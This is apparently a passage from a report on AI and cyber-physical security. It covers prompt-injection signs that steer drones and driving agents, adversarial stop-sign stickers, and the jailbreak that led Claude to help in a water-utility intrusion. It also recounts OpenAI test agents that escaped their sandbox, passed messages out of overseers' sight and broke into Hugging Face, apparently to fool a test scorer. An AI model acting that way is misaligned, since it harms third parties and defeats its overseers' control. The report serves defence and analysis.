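Nassi and colleagues adapted their risk ratings from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They gave each attack six marks from 0 to 3, with higher marks for easier attacks, and averaged them to get a likelihood score. By their description, opening a window earns 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the victim, 3 for preparation time and 2 for the user's involvement. The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely".

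The researchers then rated each threat's risk by combining its likelihood with its impact. They rated the window attack critical, because someone could photograph the user at home or climb in, and the boiler and light attacks high. They report that 73% of the threats were high or critical, but their list puts 10 of 14 (71%) in that range.

"Very likely" here means easy to attempt. None of the six marks measures how often the attack works or how many people are trying it, so the ratings are more useful for ranking the attacks than for estimating how many homes are in danger.

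The researchers reported the problem on 22 February 2025. Google says it then required users to confirm sensitive actions such as controlling devices, tightened its handling of suspicious links, and improved its classifiers for injected instructions. It also says it reran the original attacks and many variations to check the fixes. The confirmation step is probably the most dependable of these measures, because ordinary code can enforce it however the attacker words the instructions. Users may approve some requests out of habit, but they would probably notice a request to open a window when they had only said "thanks".

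Nassi and colleagues estimate that a full set of defences would cut the likelihood score to about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely", and lower the risk of the window attack from critical to medium. Their estimate assumes that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of expensive processors and months of work. That seems optimistic for any filters in the set, given what Nasr and colleagues found about adaptive attackers.

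### Adversarial examples

Cars and drones also act on what their cameras record, which an attacker can change without sending them anything. The classic method is the adversarial example. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the model, and *J* a measure of the model's error. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise *J*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*

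In words, the attacker makes the error as large as possible while changing no pixel by more than ε. (This ε limits the change in brightness and is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.) In a targeted attack, the attacker instead pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 45".

Suppose a simple model decides whether a picture shows a stop sign. The picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each brightness by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. A total above zero means "stop sign", and one photo scores +0.6.

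The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, a hundredth of the full range. They darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one, so each pixel lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Over 10,000 pixels, the score drops by 1.0, to −0.4. The model no longer detects a stop sign, although the photo looks the same to a person. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.01.

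Real image models are far more complicated, but an attacker who has the weights can still calculate which way to nudge each pixel.

### Stickers on a stop sign

A 1% change to a real road sign would be lost in the printing, the daylight and the camera's errors. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) therefore made visible changes that resembled graffiti. Their program searched for one pattern that would fool the model on average across many photos of a sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. It limited the pattern to a few patches on the sign and to colours a printer could reproduce.

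Researchers designed black and white stickers to make their image-recognition model misread a stop sign, then stuck them on a real one. The model misread the sign as intended in all of the lab images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

The experiment became famous, but it did not show that the attack would work on a car. The team had built the model they attacked and knew its weights. The model was also a classifier, which only has to name the sign in a picture, whereas a car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a street scene. The title of a reply published the same year states its finding: *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt's team later extended their method to one detector, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial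 system.

### Why production cars are harder to fool

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how far such results carry over to commercially sold cars. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands in the US and tried to keep the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs. They used three published attacks, including Eykholt's, without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed on all three runs. The other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' inventors tested them on recognition models they weren't designed for.

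Part of the explanation may be how cars store what they detect. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. These cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its position.

This makes hiding a sign much harder than making a false one appear. Suppose a car looks at a sign *n* times, and the attack succeeds on each look with probability *p*. To hide the sign, the attack must succeed on every look, which has probability *p*^*n*. A false sign needs to be detected only once, so the probability that it appears is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with repeated prompt injections. With ten looks, an attack that succeeds on 90% of looks hides the sign only 35% of the time, while one that succeeds on 20% makes a false sign appear 89% of the time. Successive looks at the same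 sign aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the difference.

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art, some with pandas in them, but that a detector identifies as road signs. An attacker could print one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. In a survey, 21% of people thought the pictures showed a real sign, and 41% thought them likely to appear in daily life.

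On a sunny afternoon, the team drove two production cars past the pictures ten times for each arrangement. In 97% of the runs, the car's display showed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign. Two of the researchers had also worked on the study of four cars, so they knew about the memory effect and cleared it between runs.

The researchers report only what the two cars displayed. They tested emergency stops in simulation, where the car stopped in all ten runs. A person driving at 100 km/h would probably ignore a 5 km/h limit on the dashboard, but a car that obeyed the sign automatically could cause a rear-end collision.

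Even the better attacks weaken with distance and poor light. From far away a sign covers few pixels, so the pattern loses its fine detail, and an oblique angle squashes what remains. One open detector mistook the team's picture for a stop sign in every frame within 10 metres, but in only 17% of frames at 25 to 30 metres. The stop-sign picture had a success rate of 85.4% in sunshine and 47.8% at night against the model the team had used to design it. The fake speed limit's success rate fell only slightly at night, to 96.6%.

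A car can also check its camera against other sensors and a stored map. Radar and lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser light, can detect a pedestrian regardless of any picture nearby, and the map can show that a motorway has no 5 km/h limit. These checks are less useful on an ordinary street, because radar and lidar can't read signs and the map may be out of date. Attackers can also feed false signals to lidar. Both studies of production cars tested only sign recognition, so they don't show how a car that combines several sensors would drive.

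### Signs with written commands

Developers are now experimenting with vehicles that use language models that process images as well as text. They hope such a model can handle scenes that nobody prepared for. Because the model can also read, an attacker can inject prompts through the camera by writing instructions on a sign. Unlike an adversarial example, such a sign works when the model reads it correctly.

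In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to exploit this. They used one language model to propose short commands, pasted each onto images of the scene and tested it on the target model. They then searched for the combination of words and colours that worked most often. An attacker would need to place a sign within the camera's view, be able to query the same model, and know its task and instructions.

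The table shows the share of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows come from images that the researchers hadn't used to design the signs. The last row comes from a small robot car in a corridor, facing an obstacle with a printed sign on it.

| Task (results in %) | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
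| Drone choosing a safe roof to land on | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Drone searching for a police car | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Driving agent at a pedestrian crossing | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robot car with an obstacle ahead | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |

InternVL, an open model with eight billion parameters, looks more resistant than OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it often gave the attacker's answer even with no sign present. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o was easier to fool because it reads text better. If they are right, better vision alone won't prevent these attacks.

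The choice of words mattered more than the colours. In the landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white worked 25.5% of the time on GPT-4o, while poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked 6.3% of the time. Well-chosen words in optimised colours worked 72.8% of the time. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked on the driving agent, so a passer-by might not understand the command.

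Viewpoint also affected how well these signs worked. A sign tuned to a single image of the landing scene worked 84.4% of the time on that image but only 48.4% on new ones. Signs tuned to many images worked almost as well on new views. In a flight simulator, such a sign sent the drone to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs, whereas without it the drone always chose the safe one.

In the robot-car test, GPT-4o's written explanation included the risk that moving forward could cause a collision. The model still issued a command to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. Ordinary code could have prevented the crash by stopping the wheels whenever a distance sensor detected something close ahead, regardless of the model's command.

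Having the model ignore all text in its surroundings would cause other problems, because a car has to respond to a road worker holding up a handwritten sign and can't check the worker's identity. Burbano and colleagues argue that the vehicle must instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation, but they leave building such a defence to later work. They didn't test a commercial car, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so their percentages are weak evidence about any vehicle on the road today.

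### Unitree: one robot that could infect the next

A much simpler attack worked on robots that people had already bought. On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a way to take complete control of robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the attack affected two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1.

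The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a robot on their Wi-Fi network. Unitree protected the connection with a cryptographic key written into the software, a weakness recorded in NIST's *CVE-2025-60250* (2025). Anyone who extracted the key from one robot could use it on others. The robot then required a fixed word as proof of identity and accepted a Wi-Fi name and password. It passed this text to its operating system without checking it, so it would run a command that an attacker included in the text.

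This is called command injection, and like SQL injection it has a reliable fix. The attack did not involve the robot's AI and would have worked just as well on a printer with the same software.

An attacker has to be within Bluetooth range but needs no account and no help from the owner. GCVE's *CVE-2025-60017* (2025), a record of the command-injection flaw, rates the attack as complex to carry out but potentially severe in what an attacker could alter or disable. Makris and Finisterre also warned that an infected robot could find other Unitree robots nearby and take them over with no further action by the attacker. The published accounts don't report an outbreak of this kind.

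Labs, universities and some police departments use these robots, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. It also cites an audit by the company Alias Robotics, which found that the G1 sent data about itself to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its user.

According to BeyondMachines, a security news service, Unitree told the researchers that a proper fix would take quarters or years, and later stopped replying. No patch was available when the researchers published their findings. BeyondMachines advised owners to turn off Bluetooth when they didn't need it and to keep the robots on a separate network. On 29 September, Unitree said that most of the fixes were complete and updates would follow soon. There seems to be no independent confirmation that the updates reached every model or closed the flaw.

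### The Jeep recall

Carmakers had a similar shock ten years earlier, from an attack that involved no AI. In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee over the internet while someone was driving it on an elevated freeway in St. Louis. SecurityWeek describes how they got in through Uconnect, the car's connected entertainment system, then reached other controls and shut off the engine. The car's internet-connected radio shared a network with the parts that drive the car, so a flaw in the radio gave access to those parts.

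Three days after the demonstration became public, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the US. Matthews (2015), in *Jeep Hack*, reports that the company acted under government pressure. According to Tom's Guide's *Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Cars for Remote-Hack Fix*, it had already quietly released a software update before the hack became public. The recall drew far more attention to the update, but owners still had to have it installed. The company also blocked remote access to certain vehicle systems at the network level, which required nothing from owners or dealers, according to MotorwayAmerica's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million vehicles to install anti-hacking software* (2015).

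Fiat Chrysler said that no unlawful remote hack of its vehicles had ever occurred in the real world, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*. In September 2015, when it recalled another 7,810 vehicles to prevent hacking of their radios, the company told Fortune (2015) that it knew of no injuries. It still had to treat the flaw as a safety problem, and its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, calls it a defect that "relates to motor vehicle safety" and could lead to a crash without warning. Unitree's customers received no comparable notice in September 2025, though their robots can also hurt people.

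### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

Since the Jeep recall, regulators have required some of this work to be done before a car goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 155, which sets cybersecurity rules for road vehicles, requires two assessments, as the software company itemis explains in *UNECE R155*. An approval authority audits the manufacturer's cyber security management system, meaning its procedures for finding, assessing and treating risks during development, in production and while the cars are in use. The authority also assesses each new type of vehicle. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022), for instance, has separate procedures for auditing the company and testing the vehicle. A vehicle type can't get approval in the EU unless both it and its manufacturer pass.

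The rules have applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security vendor VicOne. Many manufacturers meet them using ISO/SAE 21434, the standard that Nassi and colleagues adapted for calendar invitations.

These duties suit a case like the Jeep's. A risk assessment should reveal a path from the radio to the engine, and the manufacturer must keep watching for attacks after the sale. The duties don't help owners of Unitree's robots, which aren't road vehicles.

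It is less clear whether the regulation covers attacks on the driving model itself. Its list of threats deals mainly with servers, communication links, software updates and external connections. Manufacturers must also assess any other relevant risk, and a picture that a car misreads as a speed limit sign seems to qualify. But the regulation defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components, and a manufacturer could argue that a poster beside the road doesn't threaten any component.

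Regulators have considered related questions. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*, an index of the official documents, lists a November 2022 French review of whether the regulation suits automated driving. In June 2023 the responsible UN forum adopted a supplement with better explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023). In the regulation, spoofing chiefly means false messages, such as fake satellite-positioning signals, rather than misleading physical surroundings.

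Even if an authority decides that fake signs count, it will have trouble judging whether a manufacturer has done enough. Fiat Chrysler could block the attackers' route into the Jeep, and a tester could confirm the fix. Retraining a sign-recognition model, by contrast, only makes some misreadings rarer. No. 155 sets no limit on how many false signs a car may accept, so the authority would have to decide on one, including under which conditions and against how determined an attacker it applies.

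## The Monterrey water utility: AI and industrial control systems

In January 2026 an attacker inside the office network of the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, had Anthropic's Claude explore that network. Claude found a server linking the office computers to the systems that monitor and control the utility's equipment, and recommended it as a priority target. The attacker hadn't asked about such systems. Every attempt to log in to the server failed, and the attacker moved on to stealing data elsewhere.

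The break-in was part of a larger campaign. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, attributes attacks on nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026 to the same unknown group or person, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Gambit recovered many of the attacker's files, including long conversations with Claude. It asked Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for industrial plants, to study the intrusion at the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them scripts that AI had written.

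Records from the attacker's side are unusually direct evidence of how someone used AI, but Gambit's wider claims are less certain. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Gambit published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, and that two of the bodies it listed as victims disagreed. The state of Jalisco denied a breach, and the national electoral institute said it had found none.

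### What the AI contributed

Claude did most of the technical work inside the utility's network. It wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for jobs such as collecting passwords and moving from one computer to the next, and it revised the program whenever something failed. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. The techniques were all publicly known. Dragos thinks the main gain was speed, since work that would normally take days or weeks took hours.

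Claude also supplied knowledge that the attacker seems to have lacked. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker understood operational technology (OT), and someone without that understanding might have passed over the server's login page. Claude recognised the software behind the page as a gateway to industrial systems within hours of gaining access to the office network. It rated the software a valuable target because water supply is critical infrastructure.

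It is hard to say how much difference this made. Dragos had no similar intrusion carried out without AI for comparison, and an attacker could have learned the same thing by looking up the software's name, though they would first have needed a reason to look it up.

### A password stopped the attack

The gateway's login page asked for a single password. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guesses, none of which worked. The simplest explanation is that the utility had replaced the default password with one that was hard to guess, which Paradox had failed to do for its test account on McHire.

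Dragos found no evidence that the attacker entered the control systems or could observe them. Nobody has published an account of what a successful login would have allowed the attacker to do. Software of this type can both monitor and control equipment, but an owner may restrict it to monitoring.

Dragos, which sells monitoring for control networks, concludes that plants can no longer rely on prevention alone and also need to monitor those networks. Monterrey is an imperfect example because prevention worked there, although it depended on a single password. A second login check, such as a code from a phone, would have made a correct guess useless, and monitoring could have alerted staff to the burst of failed logins.

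### What Anthropic and OpenAI replied

The attacker was Claude's user, so this was misuse of the model. When the attacker claimed to be doing authorised security testing, Claude at first resisted, objecting that a genuine tester would have no need to delete logs. The attacker then gave Claude a detailed written plan instead of arguing, and this jailbreak worked.

Anthropic said in February that it had investigated the activity, disrupted it and banned the accounts. It also said that Claude had kept refusing some requests during the campaign, and that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes that could disrupt misuse.

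OpenAI said at the time that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules, and that it had banned the accounts. In May, after Dragos published its report, OpenAI acknowledged to Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*) that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems, but said this kind of analysis also has legitimate uses.

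Both statements can be true. A model can refuse to help with a break-in and still summarise a stolen document, since the document looks the same whoever uploads it. But Gambit says ChatGPT also advised the attacker on moving through networks and on which credentials to use. OpenAI doesn't mention that in its replies.

Neither company could have banned an attacker who ran an open model privately.

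### How common such attacks are

By November 2026 several governments were reporting attacks with agentic offensive frameworks, programs that use language models to automate the stages of a break-in. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued an alert about them on 30 November. The frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" that attackers use, according to the alert as quoted by MeriTalk, but they let attackers work faster and target more organisations by more routes. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations, but didn't say how many.

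The alert fits what happened in Monterrey, where Claude applied known methods quickly. Greater speed and lower cost can still change who gets attacked. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but an AI agent can also study a small organisation's old and forgotten systems. Roth adds that an alert may arrive in seconds, while deciding to take a system offline can take an hour. A water utility might need longer, because going offline could interrupt the supply.

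On 26 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said it had confirmed five attacks using AI agents, the first in the country, and that four had succeeded. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reported that three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and that two of those three succeeded without causing major disruption. Two days earlier the agency had said that every known attack had succeeded, and it hasn't explained the change.

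Four out of five isn't a reliable success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation that repels an attack may never learn that an AI agent was behind it. The targets are also unclear. CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says* cites the Swiss broadcaster SRF as saying that they included electricity, water and telecommunications providers. The Hacker News mentions those three only as examples of what Switzerland counts as critical infrastructure. None of these accounts describes an AI agent reaching the equipment itself, and an attacker who can read a water company's email may still be unable to control its pumps.

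An earlier US warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), concerns programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and operate machinery such as pumps and valves. The National Security Agency issued it on 19 August with CISA, the FBI and two other agencies. Unidentified attackers were using AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against US controllers that were exposed to the internet or poorly protected. The agencies thought the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. They reported no damage from the scripts.

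In May, Dragos judged that current models gave attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. The August advisory doesn't quite contradict this, because the scripts exploited known weaknesses. But the agencies wrote that AI had dramatically reduced the time and expertise needed to write working attacks on controllers. That should worry the operators of any plant that depends on attackers not understanding its equipment.

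Other attackers did disrupt industrial controllers in 2026. *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026) describes attacks by Iran-affiliated groups that interrupted operations at US organisations and cost them money. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* mentions a July attack on the control systems of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement. Neither article attributes these attacks to AI, so the clearest cases of disruption this year apparently didn't require it.

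The official advice is much the same with or without AI: take controllers off the internet, install security updates, require strong logins and separate the networks. Small utilities may struggle to follow it. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, head of the security company iCounter, said that a utility with 900 employees may have one IT person covering everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. His industry sells help with this problem, but his description of a small public utility is believable.

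### AI that the plant's owner installs

AI can also affect a plant when its owner installs it there. In December 2025, a month before the Monterrey intrusion, CISA and its Australian counterpart, with agencies from five other countries, published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It covers machine learning in general as well as language models. Near the equipment, plants mostly use models that make predictions from sensor readings, while language models are more common in the business offices.

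Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

Understanding AI means knowing how it can fail in a plant. One problem is drift, where a model becomes less accurate because conditions no longer match its training data. For example, if a model was trained on a pump's normal vibration and the utility then replaced the motor, the model might flag the new motor's vibration as a fault, or miss a real fault. Staff can also lose the manual skills they need to run the equipment if the AI fails. The guidance suggests training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

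The guidance illustrates the second principle with a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, the company sets targets, including 25% less downtime, and requires false alarms to be rare so that operators don't tire of them. The company should also consider whether an established technology would meet its needs. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so the guidance advises owners to require vendors to disclose it and to let owners switch it off.

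Governance means deciding who is responsible for the system and testing it away from live equipment first. The owner should set a level of performance below which the plant goes back to conventional automation. The fourth principle, on daily operation, covers logging what the AI receives and recommends, setting safe limits for the equipment, and involving a person in important decisions.

The agencies warn that AI can lead to bypassed safety processes. An attacker might manipulate a model or its data to get around a protective measure, and the guidance lists prompt injection among the risks. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. The models can produce plausible but false information, and the agencies doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself. AI could still help with less critical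 work, such as scheduling maintenance.

Human approval has the weakness already seen with coding agents, whose users accept most requests. The guidance also warns that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can get worse before operators notice it. A plant therefore needs protections that don't depend on someone paying attention.

### Protections that predate AI

Industrial engineers have long designed plants on the assumption that any one control may fail. A common scheme, the Purdue model, divides a plant's computers and devices into levels. Sensors and pumps are at level 0, their controllers at level 1, and the systems that supervise them at levels 2 and 3. Firewalls and a buffer zone separate these from the business network, at levels 4 and 5, so that someone who breaks into an office computer can't go straight to a controller. In Monterrey, an intruder on the office network could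 open the gateway's login page, so a password, rather than a network barrier, protected the gateway.

A one-way data link is stricter than a firewall because its hardware can send data out of the plant but cannot carry anything back. An AI system on the business side can analyse pump readings without being able to send the pump a command, whatever text it has read. However, staff still need another route for software updates and repairs, and an attacker may use that.

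Manual fallback means staff can run the plant without its usual automation. It only works if enough people on each shift know how to operate the valves and pumps, so the loss of skill that the guidance describes would weaken it. CISA's CI Fortify programme prepares infrastructure operators to keep services going during a conflict, and The Record reports that concern about AI was one of the main reasons for the programme.

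The last protection is an independent safety system with its own sensors, controller and way of stopping the equipment. Its only function is to shut the equipment down when a measurement such as pressure or temperature crosses a fixed limit.

### One pump recommendation, layer by layer

Suppose a utility uses an AI model on its business network to recommend pump speeds that save electricity. At its full speed of 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm), the pump produces a pressure of 10 bar. Pressure rises roughly with the square of the speed, so

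pressure ≈ 10 bar × (speed / 1,500)²

The pump normally runs at 1,200 rpm, which gives 6.4 bar. The town's old pipes can withstand 8 bar.

One night the model recommends 1,500 rpm. The cause might be drift, a broken sensor or an injected instruction. The one-way link prevents the model from setting the speed itself, so the recommendation appears on an operator's screen. A tired operator who is used to good recommendations types it in, though an alert one would reject it.

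The pump's controller rejects the command because an engineer has programmed it to block any speed above 1,300 rpm, which corresponds to about 7.5 bar. The pump stays at 1,200 rpm, and the limit works whether or not anyone knows why the recommendation was wrong.

If the engineer had set the limit too high, or an intruder had removed it, the pump would speed up and the pressure would rise. At 8 bar a separate pressure switch would cut the power. The switch needs its own sensor, because a faulty shared one could give the model, the operator and the safety system the same false reading.

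A recommended speed that is too low is harder to deal with. At 600 rpm the pressure falls to 1.6 bar. Water needs about 1 bar for every 10 metres it has to climb, so homes more than about 16 metres above the pump would get none. The upper speed limit allows this setting, and the pressure switch doesn't react. Stopping the pump protects the pipes when pressure is too high, but here it would make the shortage worse. The utility also needs a minimum speed in the controller, a low-pressure alarm and staff who can take over.

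### Triton: an attack on the safety system

In 2017 attackers installed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were designed to shut the plant down if conditions became dangerous.

Each controller had several processors that checked one another's work, and when a check failed, the controllers treated it as a fault and shut the plant down. FireEye, a security company that investigated, thought the attackers had triggered the shutdown by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage. According to a US indictment made public in 2022, the malware caused two emergency shutdowns.

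Triton is good evidence for designing safety equipment to stop the plant whenever the equipment itself has a fault. The attack caused shutdowns that interrupted production, but they also led to the attackers' discovery.

The attack also showed that network connections can make a safety system less independent, because the attackers could reach the controllers through the plant's network. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. If the malware had worked as intended, the safety system might have appeared normal while failing to respond to dangerous pressure. The attackers could then have used the ordinary controls to create that pressure.

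Triton's makers used no language model and needed detailed knowledge of an uncommon product. That knowledge may be getting easier to acquire, since the August 2026 advisory lists safety controllers among the devices that attackers were targeting with AI-written scripts. A plant can put its safety controllers on a separate network and keep each controller's key in the locked position. The utility can also fit the pump with a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high and has no software to attack.

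## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: serious disruption with no hijacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were trying to pass a test. Nobody had hijacked them, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off to learn what its models could do without them. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers, and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at hard tasks and cooperate with other agents. The research model did most of the damage, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

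### Two months of warnings

The first signs came in May, during training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which was impossible because it had no internet access. It tried to get online and failed. Four days later another agent needed a protein database it couldn't reach. It left a note in an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages, asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents came across the note and added their own, and they began using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. At about that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden connections.

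On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The test ran for another week, until the agents' heavy use made the package service unavailable late on 4 July. While investigating the outage, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

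On 8 July agents got out of their sandbox again and reached the internet. Two days later one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its systems.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't yet know its agents were responsible. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led staff to stop the tests. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

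### The damage and the number of agents

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also obtained credentials for other parts of the company and copied four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the incident, which recovered about 17,600 actions. The company's investigators found that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. One agent changed a private code repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's software, but nobody released it. A malicious change that reached Hugging Face's many users could have done far more harm than the theft.

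On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an outside account of the attack. Two METR staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν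 μόνοι τους* ("OpenAI's AI agents coordinated on their own") gives the exact figure as 688. The agents were separate runs of the same few OpenAI models.

The investigators examined only the week from 7 to 13 July. Reading the logs by hand would have taken too long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but weren't confident they would have detected one.

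### What the agents were after

The available accounts agree that the agents broke in because of the test, but differ on what they were looking for. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions online, and Hugging Face's investigators also thought they were after reference solutions. METR and Redwood told Forlini that by then the agents could already produce an answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it properly. In their account, the agents' main problem was that the automatic scorer might reject such an answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

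The difference affects the remedy. If the agents were trying to get answers, OpenAI could remove the incentive by keeping the answers off any system an agent might reach. If they were trying to deceive the scorer, any system with information about the scoring becomes a possible target, and those systems are much harder to list in advance. METR's version rests on more direct evidence, because METR had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. But such reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model acted as it did.

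Newsbeast reports that many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face went beyond the test, and that nearly all of those agents took part anyway. Clearer limits might therefore have made little difference. Forlini notes that OpenAI hasn't published the instructions it gave the agents, so it is hard to be sure.

### Failures that any security team would recognise

The package service gave many test programs the same credential, which let them write files as well as fetch packages. The agents set up their first message board without hacking, because the credential let them leave notes and read each other's. Separate read-only credentials would have prevented that, with little disruption to the tests. OpenAI removed the shared credential after the July outage, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages.

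The exposure of the 14 tokens was a failure outside OpenAI. Their owners, or someone else who held them, had left the working tokens in a public dataset, where any criminal could have found them. Cloudflare's customers had similarly pasted keys into support cases. A service can reduce this risk by scanning public files for its own tokens and cancelling any it finds. Hugging Face also had flaws in the software that processes datasets, one of which let the agents run commands on its servers.

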